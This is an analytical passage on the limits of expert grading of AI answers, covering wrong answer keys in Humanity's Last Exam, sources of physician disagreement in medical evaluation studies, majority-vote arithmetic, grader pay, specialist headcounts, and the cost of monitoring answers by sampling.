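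The paper's authors all work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and a developer benefits when repairs to an exam raise scores. There is little sign that they favoured their own product, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, less than four of the other six models did. The use of models in the checking is a bigger concern. Experts were more likely to re-examine a key if strong models disagreed with it, whereas a key that contained the same mistake as the models' answers was not flagged. The repairs could therefore raise scores even if all of them were correct. Zhai and colleagues treated agreement between models as a reason for experts to look again and never as proof, which reduces this bias but can't remove it.

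### Why hard questions collect wrong keys

Selecting exam questions that models fail also selects for wrong answer keys. A question with a wrong key passes this test almost automatically, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, whereas a question with a correct key passes only if the models can't answer it.

The effect can be large. Suppose that contributors recorded the wrong answer in only 3% of their 70,000 attempts, and that all of these passed the screening by AI models. Then 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers, or 16%, would have wrong keys. Nobody has measured the real rate, and many attempts were presumably new versions of the same question. But even careful contributors could have produced the error rate that the exam's organisers found.

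When every model disagrees with an expert, the expert has some reason to check the answer again. The rules also gave contributors a reason to welcome that disagreement, because they could submit a question only if the models failed. FutureHouse blamed this incentive for questions that are more like trick questions than tests of research knowledge. One asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The recorded answer is oganesson, but people have made only five atoms of it, and it may not be a gas.

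If some questions looked hard only because their answer keys were wrong, they should be fairly easy once repaired. The scores fit this prediction. Grok 4.1 got 43% on the changed questions after repair and, if these are 26% of the exam, only about 24% on the rest. GPT-5.2 got 52% on the changed questions and about 40% on the rest. But models helped with the repairs, which could have produced the same pattern, so this evidence is only suggestive.

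### How wrong keys distort high scores

The same reasoning applies when a new model takes the finished exam. Let e be the share of keys that are wrong, and let a be the probability that the model correctly answers a question with a sound key. Assume for now that the model never matches a wrong key. It then loses marks on a share e of the questions because of the key, and on a share (1 − e)(1 − a) because of its own mistakes. The share of its marked failures that are due to the key is:

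e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

If 5% of keys are wrong, they account for 10% of the questions marked wrong for a model with a = 0.5, 21% at 0.8 and 51% at 0.95. The share rises because the model makes fewer mistakes of its own while the number of wrong keys stays the same. On GPQA Diamond, four wrong keys out of 198 could account for more than half of the roughly seven questions that the leading model missed.

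The formula's denominator is the share of questions marked wrong, so the formula simplifies to e / (1 − reported score). The table applies the formula to Humanity's Last Exam, using the organisers' 15.4% for the whole exam and the two estimates for biology and chemistry.

| Reported score | Whole exam, 15.4% of keys wrong | Biology and chemistry, 18% wrong | Biology and chemistry, 29% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
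| 25% | 21% | 24% | 39% |
| 40% | 26% | 30% | 48% |
| 60% | 39% | 45% | 73% |
| 80% | 77% | 90% | Score not possible |

GPT-5 scored highest in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, at 25%. In the comparison by Zhai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro led with 40% on the original text-only questions. At those scores, most answers marked wrong are still the model's errors. Models have improved a great deal since, so the lower rows of the table probably describe the current leaders better. About two in five answers marked wrong would be due to errors in the key at a score of 60%, and more than three in four at 80%.

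On these assumptions, no model can score above 85% on the whole exam, or above 71% to 82% in biology and chemistry. The organisers acknowledge such a limit, which they call a noise ceiling, and plan a regularly updated version of the exam for when models approach it. Until then, scores could fail to clearly reflect differences in ability between models close to the ceiling.

Models sometimes match a wrong key, contrary to the earlier assumption. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues later changed, models had scored between 8% and 20% under the original wording and keys. Some of these answers were right all along, because the revision only tidied the notation. In other cases the model may have made the same mistake as the contributor, or seen the published answer in training. If a model matches 20% of wrong keys, the 51% in the earlier example falls to 46%, so the correction is small.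 If the estimated error rate is right, a model could score well above the ceiling only by reproducing many wrong answers, most likely because it had seen the key.

These error rates don't measure how often experts are wrong when they grade carefully. Contributors had an incentive to submit questions that models failed, reviewers had five minutes, and the difficulty test increased the proportion of errors. The evidence against the second premise is therefore only that an expert's answer, briefly reviewed by another expert, is not accurate enough to grade models that are usually right. The 689 uncertain questions are harder to interpret. Zhai and colleagues used this category when they lacked the right expertise, when they lacked an authoritative reference, and when experts still disagreed. Only the lack of expertise is clearly a shortage of experts, and continued disagreement would make the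 question a contested item.

Better models could also reduce the expert time needed to find wrong keys. If a model scores 80% on the 2,500 public questions and 15.4% of the keys are wrong, then about 385 of its 500 answers marked wrong are due to the key. Experts could find nearly all the wrong keys by checking only those 500 questions. They would miss any key that contains the same mistake as the model's answer. They should work out their own answers before seeing the model's.

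## When experts disagree

Humanity's Last Exam reports an expert disagreement rate of about 15%, but that figure doesn't show why the experts disagreed. A reviewer may have misread the question, or the question may have two defensible answers. Anyone paying for grading needs to know which, because a second opinion can correct a misreading but can't settle a question that has two defensible answers.

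### Four causes and their remedies

In the simplest case, one grader has made a mistake. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. A senior haematologist settled their disagreements, some of which came from an error or omission too small to alter a clinical decision. Another rater can usually settle these by rereading the record, and sometimes the original grader can. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on settling disputes over errors in medical answers, gives an example of a medical expert who at first found no error but changed the judgement after reading the comments. If the grader lacks the necessary knowledge, the second rater has to come from the right specialty, or both may make the same mistake.

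Graders with the same medical knowledge can disagree when a question is ambiguous. One question in the marking guide for a recent German study is which blood group is the universal donor. The expected answer is "O negative", and graders must reject "O" as too vague. Without that instruction, one physician might accept "O" because the question asks only for a blood group, and another might reject it because O-positive blood can harm some recipients. Adding a third physician would only show which reading was more popular, but rewording the question to ask for the rhesus factor as well would end the disagreement.

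Sometimes the question is clear but the case leaves out a fact that the grader needs. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) calls such items "impossible", to distinguish them from items with ambiguous instructions. For example, in *Automating Clavien–Dindo classification with large language models in percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, Perrone, Danilovic and colleagues (2026) had chatbots and urologists grade the severity of complications after kidney-stone surgery. One complication was an abscess beside the kidney that surgeons had drained. Microsoft's Copilot replied that the grade depended on whether they drained it through the skin or by open surgery. Two urologists who assumed different procedures could both apply the scale properly and would still give different grades, a disagreement that the operation notes would resolve.

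Experts may also disagree because the question itself is unsettled. Two cardiologists may disagree about whether a healthy 90-year-old should start a drug that no trial has tested at that age. A trial could resolve this, but until someone runs one, neither can show that the other is wrong. Other disagreements depend on values. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, interviewed three psychiatrists who had rated chatbot responses to people in distress. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. There is currently no way to show which of them has the right priorities.

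*Data Annotation as Measurement* reports that managers of labelling projects often treat every disagreement as an error, even though widespread disagreement more likely points to ambiguous instructions or missing information. The main cause of disagreement varies with the subject. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes work by Sandri and colleagues, who sorted disagreements into sloppy labelling, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the main cause for offensive language.

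Medicine may be different. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed physicians' marks on AI answers in HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. Other physicians had already labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% when neither applied. Genuine medical uncertainty therefore made almost no difference to how often they disagreed. One possible reason is that physicians can agree that an AI should say when a question is unsettled.

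Bad graders don't explain much of the disagreement either. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context and ambiguous wording are the most promising faults to fix, but they account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained.

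### A panel of ten German physicians

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) measured how well physicians agree on very short answers. It used flashcards from a collection popular with German medical students, each with one gap to fill. Five language models filled the gap on 3,800 cards, giving 19,000 answers. Physicians, who could see the card's own answer for guidance, marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it. The set deliberately included many answers that were wrong or phrased differently from the card's. On four-fifths of the cards, no model had reproduced the card's answer word for word.

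All ten physicians marked the answers on the same 200 cards. On average, two physicians gave the same mark 84.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed much less on whether a question was easy, medium or hard. For this, Philipp and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha has the same scale as kappa, but it works with any number of graders and can give more weight to large disagreements. Here, a disagreement between "easy" and "hard" counted four times as much as a disagreement of one step. Alpha was 0.21 for difficulty, compared with 0.60 for correctness. The marking guide explained what made an answer correct, with examples, but left difficulty to each physician's impression. A question about seizures will seem easier to a neurologist than to a paediatrician.

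Gaps in knowledge probably caused some of the disagreement about correctness too. The panel members were all authors of the paper, and eight of its ten medical doctors work in neurology departments. The flashcards prepare students for a general medical examination, so the panel members were domain experts on only some of the questions. The typical physician abstained on about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest.

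Two physicians marked each of the 18,000 answers on the remaining 3,600 cards. They left 2,770 answers without a majority verdict, because they disagreed or both abstained. Another physician then reviewed these answers, which produced a majority on 2,537 of them, or 92%. Any third vote breaks a tie between two graders, so this figure mainly reflects how often the extra physician was willing to give a mark. One person therefore decided about one in seven of the verdicts on these cards. The extra ratings also created 120 new ties, on answers that only one of the first two physicians had been willing to mark. After this review, 2% of all 19,000 answers still had no verdict.

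The physicians' disagreements on the 200 shared cards were concentrated on certain answers, as one would expect if some questions were ambiguous, contested or outside most of the panel's expertise. If the physicians had made only random slips, spread evenly over the answers, 84.1% agreement would mean that each was right about 91% of the time (0.913² + 0.087² = 0.841). The majority verdict of nine colleagues would then almost always be right, so each physician would match it about 91% of the time. The actual figure was lower, at 88.3%. The physicians never discussed their marks, so it is unknown how many disagreements discussion would have resolved.

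Philipp and colleagues also had nine language models mark the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a kappa of 0.694 with the panel's majority. This should be compared with 0.709, the average kappa between one physician and the majority of the other nine. Both figures are higher than the 0.61 between pairs of physicians because a majority vote removes many individual slips. The other eight models' kappas ranged from 0.33 to 0.62.

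The best model was therefore about as good as a typical panel member at predicting the panel's verdict, but this gives no reason to think it was more likely than that member to be right where the panel was wrong. Combining five models by majority vote did not measurably improve on the best one. Of the five models that had also written answers, four graded their own answers more generously than unrelated models did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The two best models never abstained, even on the hardest questions, so abstentions could not be used to identify which of the answers they graded needed a physician's attention.

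### Why some tasks produce more agreement

Experts can disagree even when they have a precise rule to apply. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to sort 30 fictional patients into three categories of cardiovascular risk, following a European guideline. For most patients, the guideline requires clinicians to estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event with a formula called SCORE2, then compare the result with a threshold that depends on age. Patients with certain conditions, such as diabetes, go straight into a category.

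A committee of three senior cardiologists set the reference standard. The researchers measured each clinician's agreement with it using a weighted kappa, which penalises a two-category error four times as heavily as a one-category error. Individual clinicians scored from 0.15 to 0.93, and their pooled marks scored 0.52.

This range can't be due mainly to disagreement over the medicine, because the committee members independently agreed on 27 of the 30 patients and settled the other three through discussion. On the 20 patients for whom the formula was appropriate, the language models' own classifications scored between 0.15 and 0.61. When the researchers applied the formula themselves to the data the models had extracted from the notes, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. Surveys cited by Ferreira Santos and colleagues suggest that fewer than half of clinicians regularly use a risk calculator,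 so some of the eight may have judged the risk by eye. If so, using a calculator would have helped them more than adding a ninth colleague.

In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) gave nine physicians a much less precise task. The physicians rated 150 AI-written hospital discharge notes from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities, including accuracy, usefulness, thoroughness and succinctness. Their only calibration was a set of written instructions, and their ratings had an alpha of 0.33. When judging which of two models had written the better note, pairs of physicians agreed 62% to 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

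Burn and colleagues also report a score of 0.009 on Kendall's W, which measures how similarly people rank things. Nine people ranking at random would average about 0.11, so this figure is hard to interpret, and the other two are better guides. Physicians could easily agree on every fact in a discharge note and still rate it differently, because someone who wants a complete record will weigh thoroughness and succinctness differently from someone who wants to finish reading in a minute.

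The urologists agreed far more closely, at least on the headline figure. Six attending urologists and 15 residents graded 68 brief descriptions and 69 two-sentence case summaries on the Clavien–Dindo scale, which grades complications largely by the treatment they required. They used eight ordered grades and received the definitions beforehand. Their agreement was 0.93 on Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. Perrone and colleagues call this "almost perfect".

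Without partial credit, agreement fell to 0.62. The typical physician matched the reference grade exactly in 71% of cases. Partial credit is reasonable on an ordered scale, because confusing neighbouring grades usually matters less than confusing a trivial complication with a fatal one. But the physicians graded 9% of minor complications as major and 8% of major ones as minor. Earlier studies in urology reported agreement of only 0.36 to 0.49, which Perrone and colleagues think may partly reflect statistics that gave no partial credit.

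These studies used different statistics, so their results can't be ranked precisely. In both the urology and flashcard tasks, graders had a short text and a clear standard, which was a reference answer in one and a set of definitions tied to treatment in the other. The cardiovascular task also had both, but it required a calculation that clinicians could skip or get wrong. The discharge notes were longer, and the physicians had to decide for themselves what "useful" meant. A clear standard therefore seems to help only if graders can apply it reliably using the material they are given.

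### What extra graders buy

The usual response to disagreement is to add graders and take a majority vote. If each grader is right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three experts are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. With p = 0.8, this gives 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or about 90%. With five experts and the same p, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

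Graders who trained on the same textbooks may also share misconceptions. The right-hand column of the table shows the case in which every grader makes the same mistake on one answer in ten. On the other nine, they make mistakes independently and are right 89% of the time, so each grader's overall accuracy is still 80%.

| Graders voting | All errors independent | Same mistake on one answer in ten |
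|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| Very many | 100% | 90% |

Adding experts to a panel averages out their independent errors but not the errors they share. On a contested item, a larger panel only gives a better estimate of what most of the profession thinks. If 60% of specialists favour one treatment, a randomly chosen panel of three will favour the other treatment about 35% of the time, so the model's mark depends heavily on which specialists were available.

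Extra votes also use up expert time. Having two graders mark each answer, and a third only when they disagree, takes less time than having three mark every answer. If each grader is 80% accurate, two will disagree on 32% of answers, so this method needs an average of 2.32 graders per answer and is exactly as accurate as always using three. The hours needed to mark 1,000 answers once would still cover only about 430.

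Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method for MedEvalArena, a test of multiple-choice medical questions. The physicians were answering questions, not grading answers, but the same arithmetic applies. On 30 questions that only one physician answered, 73% of the answers were right. On 60 questions that two physicians answered, with a third resolving any disagreement, 92% of the final answers were right.

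The two sets contained different questions, so the larger set might have been easier, though both came from the same random sample, with equal shares from each of the six models that wrote the questions. Both sets are also small, so the margins of error are wide, from 56% to 86% for the first and 82% to 96% for the second.

The 60 questions answered by two physicians allow a fairer comparison. Both physicians were right or both were wrong on 41 of them, and exactly one was right on the other 19. Five final answers were wrong, so the physicians' individual accuracy must have been between 76% and 84%, depending on how many of those five came from pairs who were both wrong. Prem and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.50, which fits the bottom of this range. The two sets therefore seem to have been about equally hard, with accuracy of 73% and 76% before adjudication. The third physician seems to have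 added about 16 points.

That gain was probably due to luck. If individual accuracy was 76%, both physicians must have been wrong on all five questions that ended with a wrong answer, so the third physician was right on all 19 disagreements. Someone who is right 80% of the time would do this about once in 70 attempts. If errors were independent, a majority vote of three should have raised accuracy from 76% to about 85%, not 92%.

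The answer key was also open to some doubt, because language models wrote it. The physicians flagged 17 of the 90 questions as possibly inaccurate or illogical. Another physician, who had access to the medical search tool OpenEvidence, upheld the key each time, but nobody checked the other 73 questions this way.

### Two readings of low agreement

Low agreement may mean that no truth is available to grade against. Jafari and colleagues reach roughly this conclusion about mental health. Their three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight factors, using the same calibrated rubric. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between responses. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide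 and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage. Averaging their ratings would not help much, because if one psychiatrist gives a response 5 and another gives it 1, the average is 3, a rating neither of them agrees with.

*Decide less, communicate more* (2025) also found that better instructions did not bring experts into agreement. Five experts checked the same five medical claims against the same research abstracts, and agreement remained low even though the researchers had revised the task over several rounds with the experts' help. This suggests that the instructions were not to blame, but the evidence is not very strong because the sample was only five claims. In addition, 20 of the 25 verdicts were that there were no relevant abstracts, and such a lopsided split tends to lower kappa.

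The other explanation is that the graders had poor instructions or too little training. The best evidence for this is the cardiovascular study, in which eight clinicians disagreed widely about 30 patients, while three specialists who were concentrating on the calculation disagreed very little about the same patients. The HealthBench analysis also supports this, since physicians disagreed roughly twice as often when the conversation was unclear or incomplete. But training doesn't always help. When Perrone and colleagues showed their urologists a list of complications with the agreed grades and had them grade the case summaries again, their grading did not improve significantly.

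Training can also increase agreement without improving accuracy. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reached 75% concordance on breast biopsies but only 48% on borderline abnormal samples. A course could teach pathologists to classify borderline samples the same way, which would raise their agreement. Whether those classifications were correct would depend on which patients went on to develop cancer.

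Both readings probably apply to the psychiatrists. They saw short exchanges with no patient history, and Jafari and colleagues point out that the same response may help one person and harm another. More context might therefore have removed some of the disagreement. Outcome data could help show whether firm advice prevents more suicides than gentle conversation, but they couldn't settle how much risk to accept in order to respect someone's wishes. With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how much of the disagreement each reading explains.

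A better test would be to give graders the missing facts, let them read each other's reasons and have them mark the answers again. The disagreements that remained would be the best candidates for contested items. The cardiologists' committee did something close to this and had no disagreements left out of 30. But *Beyond Majority Vote* gives an example in which a fact checker and a medical expert still disagreed after adjudication. The test could miss a real disagreement, because a junior physician may give way to a senior one without being persuaded. Still, it would show whether a hospital should use its next hour of expert time to get a third opinion or to write a clearer question. The cardiovascular and HealthBench results suggest that a clearer question will often help more.

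## How many experts there are and what grading costs

Even a clear question needs someone qualified to grade the answer. The third premise of the scarcity argument is that qualified people don't have enough time to grade all the answers that need it. This is easiest to check in medicine, because professional boards publish how many specialists they have certified.

### From a million doctors to a few hundred

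The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS, 2025), which represents 24 certifying boards in the United States, counted 1,025,104 specialists with an active certificate in June 2025. Its two smallest boards, for medical genetics and for colon and rectal surgery, had fewer than 3,000 each.

Such totals are a poor guide to how many people could grade a particular answer. Suppose someone asks an AI whether pregnancy is safe for a woman who had surgery for a heart defect in infancy. Most internists would want a cardiologist's opinion, and many cardiologists would consult a colleague who specialises in adults born with heart defects. The American Board of Internal Medicine's *Candidates Certified* (2025) lists 226,756 valid certificates in general internal medicine, 30,544 in cardiovascular disease and 481 in adult congenital heart disease, or about one in that last specialty for every 470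 in general internal medicine.

Some fields are even smaller. By June 2026, the American Board of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ABMGG, 2026) had issued only 197 certificates in medical biochemical genetics, which deals with inherited faults in the body's chemistry. That total includes anyone who has since retired or died. The board had issued 401 certificates in a related laboratory specialty, clinical biochemical genetics, including 12 in 2025.

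Official figures rarely count the experts in a narrow research field, because most sciences don't certify their specialists. There is no register, for example, of people who have dissected hummingbird tails. One sample question from Humanity's Last Exam suggests how few experts there can be. It asks which syllables in a verse of the Psalms end in a consonant, according to the latest research on a medieval tradition of pronouncing Hebrew. Phan and colleagues print it with the names of four scholars whose work the answer should follow. Other Hebraists could probably check the answer against the published research, but if they disagreed, they might have to ask one of the four.

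Many certified specialists are also unavailable. ABIM warns that the number of valid certificates in a field does not equal the number of doctors practising in it. *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), reports that 24.3% of active physicians are 65 or older. Some specialists have no time, don't want the work or have a financial interest in the model. Location matters less, since most graders can work online, but a hospital that wants its own staff to grade answers about real patients may have nobody suitable nearby. ABMGG's *Number of certified specialtists* (2024) lists no medical biochemical geneticists in Alaska, Delaware, Hawaii or Iowa.

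The counts can also make experts look scarcer than they are. They leave out most specialists in other countries, and a good general cardiologist could grade many answers about congenital heart disease without the extra certificate. The number of people who can grade an answer depends on the question's difficulty as well as its subject.

### What graders earn

Several companies recruit doctors, lawyers and scientists to write questions for AI developers and grade the answers. Mercor, one of the largest, was advertising $110 to $250 an hour for doctors in September 2026, according to the Swedish news report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* in Dagens PS. Mercor's average for all professions was $111 an hour.

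Physicians' own reports are consistent with this. Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation*, which lists physicians' pay for AI work, shows a median of $170 an hour and a range of $100 to $420, based on only 23 voluntary responses. The highest rates are for rare skills. In Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*, the head of Surge AI, a competitor of Mercor, says some of its experts earn as much as $500 an hour.

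Scientists seem to earn somewhat less than doctors. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level science questions for OpenAI. Each question took about two hours, so one answer cost about $200.

*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, figures from a Mercor financial document that The Information also obtained. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, and it pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. That would be about $410 million, which would cover 3.7 million hours of work at $111 an hour. These hours include work by lawyers, programmers and financial experts, and some of the work is writing questions rather than grading answers.

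Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as the company can supply. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, Foody (2026) adds that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He may be right, but he sells access to experts, and customers and investors will pay more if they believe experts are scarce.

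Mercor's accounts don't clearly support or refute Foody's claim that experts are very hard to find. If experts were that scarce, they should be able to demand a growing share of what customers pay. But the share Mercor keeps after direct costs rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 46% in 2027. A change in what Mercor sells could explain some of the increase.

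The company's headcounts are even less useful as a measure of supply. Foody put its network at over 100,000 experts in 2026, but TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that the company claims more than five million. The larger figure is about five times the number of certified medical specialists in the United States, so it presumably includes anyone who has signed up.

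### The cost of a grade

The cost of paying graders is a simple product:

cost = answers × raters per answer × hours per rating × hourly pay

The table shows the cost of four jobs, all at $150 an hour. The first two are illustrations with round numbers. The last two use the 13,000 questions that went to human reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam, with one reviewer per question.

| Job | Answers or questions | Raters | Time per rating | Hours | Cost |
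|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test of one model | 5,000 | 3 | 15 minutes | 3,750 | $562,500 |
| A very large set of answers | 1,000,000 | 3 | 15 minutes | 750,000 | $112.5 million |
| Exam questions, brief review | 13,000 | 1 | 5 minutes | About 1,080 | $162,500 |
| Exam questions, full solution | 13,000 | 1 | 2 hours | 26,000 | $3.9 million |

The time per rating usually matters more than the hourly pay. Reported rates for experts run from roughly $100 to $500 an hour, a fivefold range. But a doctor might mark a one-word answer in a minute, while a scientist might need two hours to work through a research question, 120 times as long. In the 5,000-answer test, one-minute ratings would bring the cost down to $37,500, and two-hour ratings would raise it to $4.5 million. A test designer can save far more by asking questions with short, checkable answers than by finding cheaper experts, though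 such questions may not resemble the ones people ask.

The 5,000-answer test would cost less than $562,500 if the third rater graded only the answers on which the first two disagreed. The less often they disagreed, the closer the cost would be to $375,000.

The formula covers only what graders receive. A customer who hires them through a company that passes two-thirds of its revenue on to them pays 50% more, so the test would cost about $844,000 and the million-answer job about $169 million. The formula also leaves out the work of writing the instructions and checking that the graders are competent.

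The exam figures help explain why the organisers told reviewers to spend no more than five minutes checking an answer. Having an expert solve all 13,000 questions, at two hours each, would have taken 24 times as long as a five-minute review of each. But only 2,500 of those questions reached the public exam. Paying a second expert to solve just those, at the $100 an hour that OpenAI's question-answerers received, would have cost $500,000, the same amount the organisers offered in prizes.

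Finding those experts would have been harder than paying them. The exam covers more than 100 subjects and had nearly 1,000 contributors, so the average subject had fewer than ten. Some of the largest subjects must have had many more, so others must have had only a few. It would be far easier to spend the same $500,000 on 5,000 hours of mathematicians' time than on two hours from each of hundreds of people with the right rare specialty.

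### Scarcity as a price

Economists usually take a shortage to mean that buyers are offering too little. On this view, higher pay would persuade more experts to grade answers in their free time, so premise 3 describes a budget problem.

In late 2025, Mercor told Fast Company that it paid experts over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. By September 2026 it was paying over $4 million a day, at an average of $111 an hour. These figures imply that the work rose from about 18,000 hours a day to 36,000 while hourly pay rose by about 30%. The supply of experts therefore seems to have responded strongly to higher pay, although the mix of professions may have changed, and some of the new recruits may not have heard of the work before. The figures also don't show how many of the extra hours came from doctors or scientists.

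Recruiters can also find some specialists quickly. The head of Invisible Technologies, another company in this business, told Fast Company that a client might expect 50 experts in computational biology overnight and usable work within a week. He was promoting his company, but a firm that always failed to keep such promises would struggle to stay in business.

Mozibox's *What Doctors Are Earning to Train Medical AI* reports that several physicians spend 10 to 20 hours a week on AI training while holding full-time clinical jobs. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor who works for Mercor, told Fast Company that the hourly rate matches his clinical pay. At that rate, doctors with free evenings have a good reason to accept, but those who would have to give up clinic hours would earn no more than they do now. Recruiting them would take a higher rate, which might also have to be paid to everyone already grading.

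### Scarcity as headcount

The opposing view is that higher pay can't quickly increase the number of specialists. After college, an American cardiologist typically spends four years in medical school, three training in internal medicine and three in cardiology. A specialist in adult congenital heart disease usually trains for two more. According to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, a certified clinical geneticist needs another year of training to qualify in medical biochemical genetics, and most other specialists need two. Higher pay for graders in 2026 could therefore bring in people who finish training in the late 2030s, if it affects career choices at all.

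The medical profession is growing slowly. ABIM's *Internal Medicine Diplomate Report 2026* (2026) shows 10,383 newly certified internists in 2025 and a rise of only 1.2% in valid certificates over the year. ABMS reports that the total for all specialties fell slightly, to 1,020,705 in June 2026. More doctors are in specialist training, but their number rose by only about 3% a year between 2015 and 2025, or 34.7% overall.

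Until there are more doctors, extra grading has to come out of existing doctors' working hours or free time. The 750,000 hours in the million-answer example would be enough for 2.25 million 20-minute appointments. Patients might lose nothing if doctors graded in the evenings, but if doctors cut back their clinics, patients would wait longer so that AI developers could get better grades. The hourly rate for grading would not account for those longer waits.

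The next table shows where the number of experts begins to matter. It gives the time each American specialty would need for the two illustrative jobs if one certificate holder in ten graded for five hours a week. For medical biochemical genetics, it counts all 197 certificates as still active, which overstates the number of active holders.

| Specialty | Certificates | Grading hours a week | Time for 5,000 answers | Time for a million answers |
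|---|---|---|---|---|
| General internal medicine | 226,756 | About 113,000 | Less than a day | 7 weeks |
| Cardiovascular disease | 30,544 | About 15,000 | 2 days | 49 weeks |
| Adult congenital heart disease | 481 | About 240 | 16 weeks | 60 years |
| Medical biochemical genetics | 197 | About 100 | 38 weeks | 146 years |

The large specialties could manage to grade even a million answers. Better pay would help in the two smallest specialties, but it wouldn't be enough. If all 481 specialists in adult congenital heart disease graded for ten hours a week, they would still need three years to grade a million answers.

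Narrow fields have fewer experts, but they usually attract fewer questions too, and nobody is likely to need a million answers about adult congenital heart disease. The number of questions per expert therefore matters more than the number of experts. A million answers is about one for each certified specialist in the United States. If the questions were spread across medicine in proportion to the number of specialists in each field, rating every answer three times, at 15 minutes per rating, would take each specialist only 45 minutes.

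A serious shortage therefore arises only if questions concentrate in fields with few experts. People who write hard exams deliberately choose such fields because models already do well on common subjects. Ordinary use may also concentrate questions there if patients with rare diseases turn to AI because they can't get an appointment with one of the few doctors who know their condition.

In a tiny field, higher pay may do little to increase the number of graders. A product manager at Mercor told Fast Company that Mercor sometimes has to recruit specific people because so few in the world meet the required standard. The genetics figures make this claim believable, though recruiters often say such things. If one of those people is busy and another has a stake in the answer, doubling the fee may only raise the third's pay. The few who remain may also have trained together, which would make a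 second opinion less useful than it would be in a larger field such as cardiology.

### Occasional tests and constant monitoring

Much of this dispute is about different amounts of grading. A test of a new model needs thousands of judgements, which a small panel can provide if the answers are short. In the German flashcard study, a small panel of physicians considered nearly 49,000 answers, counting repeats. Longer answers cost more to grade, but $562,500 for a test is a modest sum for a large AI developer, though a large one for a university department. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* used only five annotators and was limited by a shortage of money as much as of scientists. Developers may be making that problem worse by paying the same scientists well.

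Training a model can require far more judgements, because each round of training produces new answers. But developers already buy expert work on roughly this scale. Mercor earned about $560 million from AI developers in the first half of 2026, which was 91% of its revenue. Hiring graders through Mercor for the million-answer job would cost roughly 30% of that $560 million, which is expensive but an amount developers could afford.

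Monitoring every answer a model gives in everyday use would take too many doctors. Suppose a popular service answers a million health questions a day and three doctors each spend 15 minutes on every answer. This would take 750,000 hours a day, or nearly 94,000 doctors working eight hours a day, seven days a week. That is about 9% of all certified specialists in the United States, and their pay would total $41 billion a year. A rich company might conceivably pay that much, but hiring so many doctors would seriously harm hospitals.

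Monitoring rarely requires grading every answer, however. If doctors graded a random 1,000 answers a day, 94 of them could do the work for about $41 million a year. If 4% of the answers were wrong, one day's sample would estimate the error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, assuming the doctors graded correctly. A dangerous mistake that occurred once in 10,000 answers would appear in the sample about once every ten days, although it would occur 100 times a day across the service.

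A company can therefore use sampling to estimate how often its model is wrong, but protecting every patient requires someone or something to check each answer before the patient acts on it. Premise 3 is true for that purpose even in the largest specialties, unless one expert judgement can be reused to grade many answers. It is false for a periodic test in a field as large as cardiology, where anyone who can't get the grading done is probably short of money. In fields with a few hundred specialists or fewer, even a test of 5,000 answers could occupy every willing grader for months.

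## Clinical studies where AI matched or beat physicians

Since 2024, several studies have reported that AI systems did better than physicians at diagnosing patients or advising on treatment. Other physicians usually graded the answers. This seems to cast doubt on whether experts can grade AI answers, because if a model diagnoses better than most internists, an internist should struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

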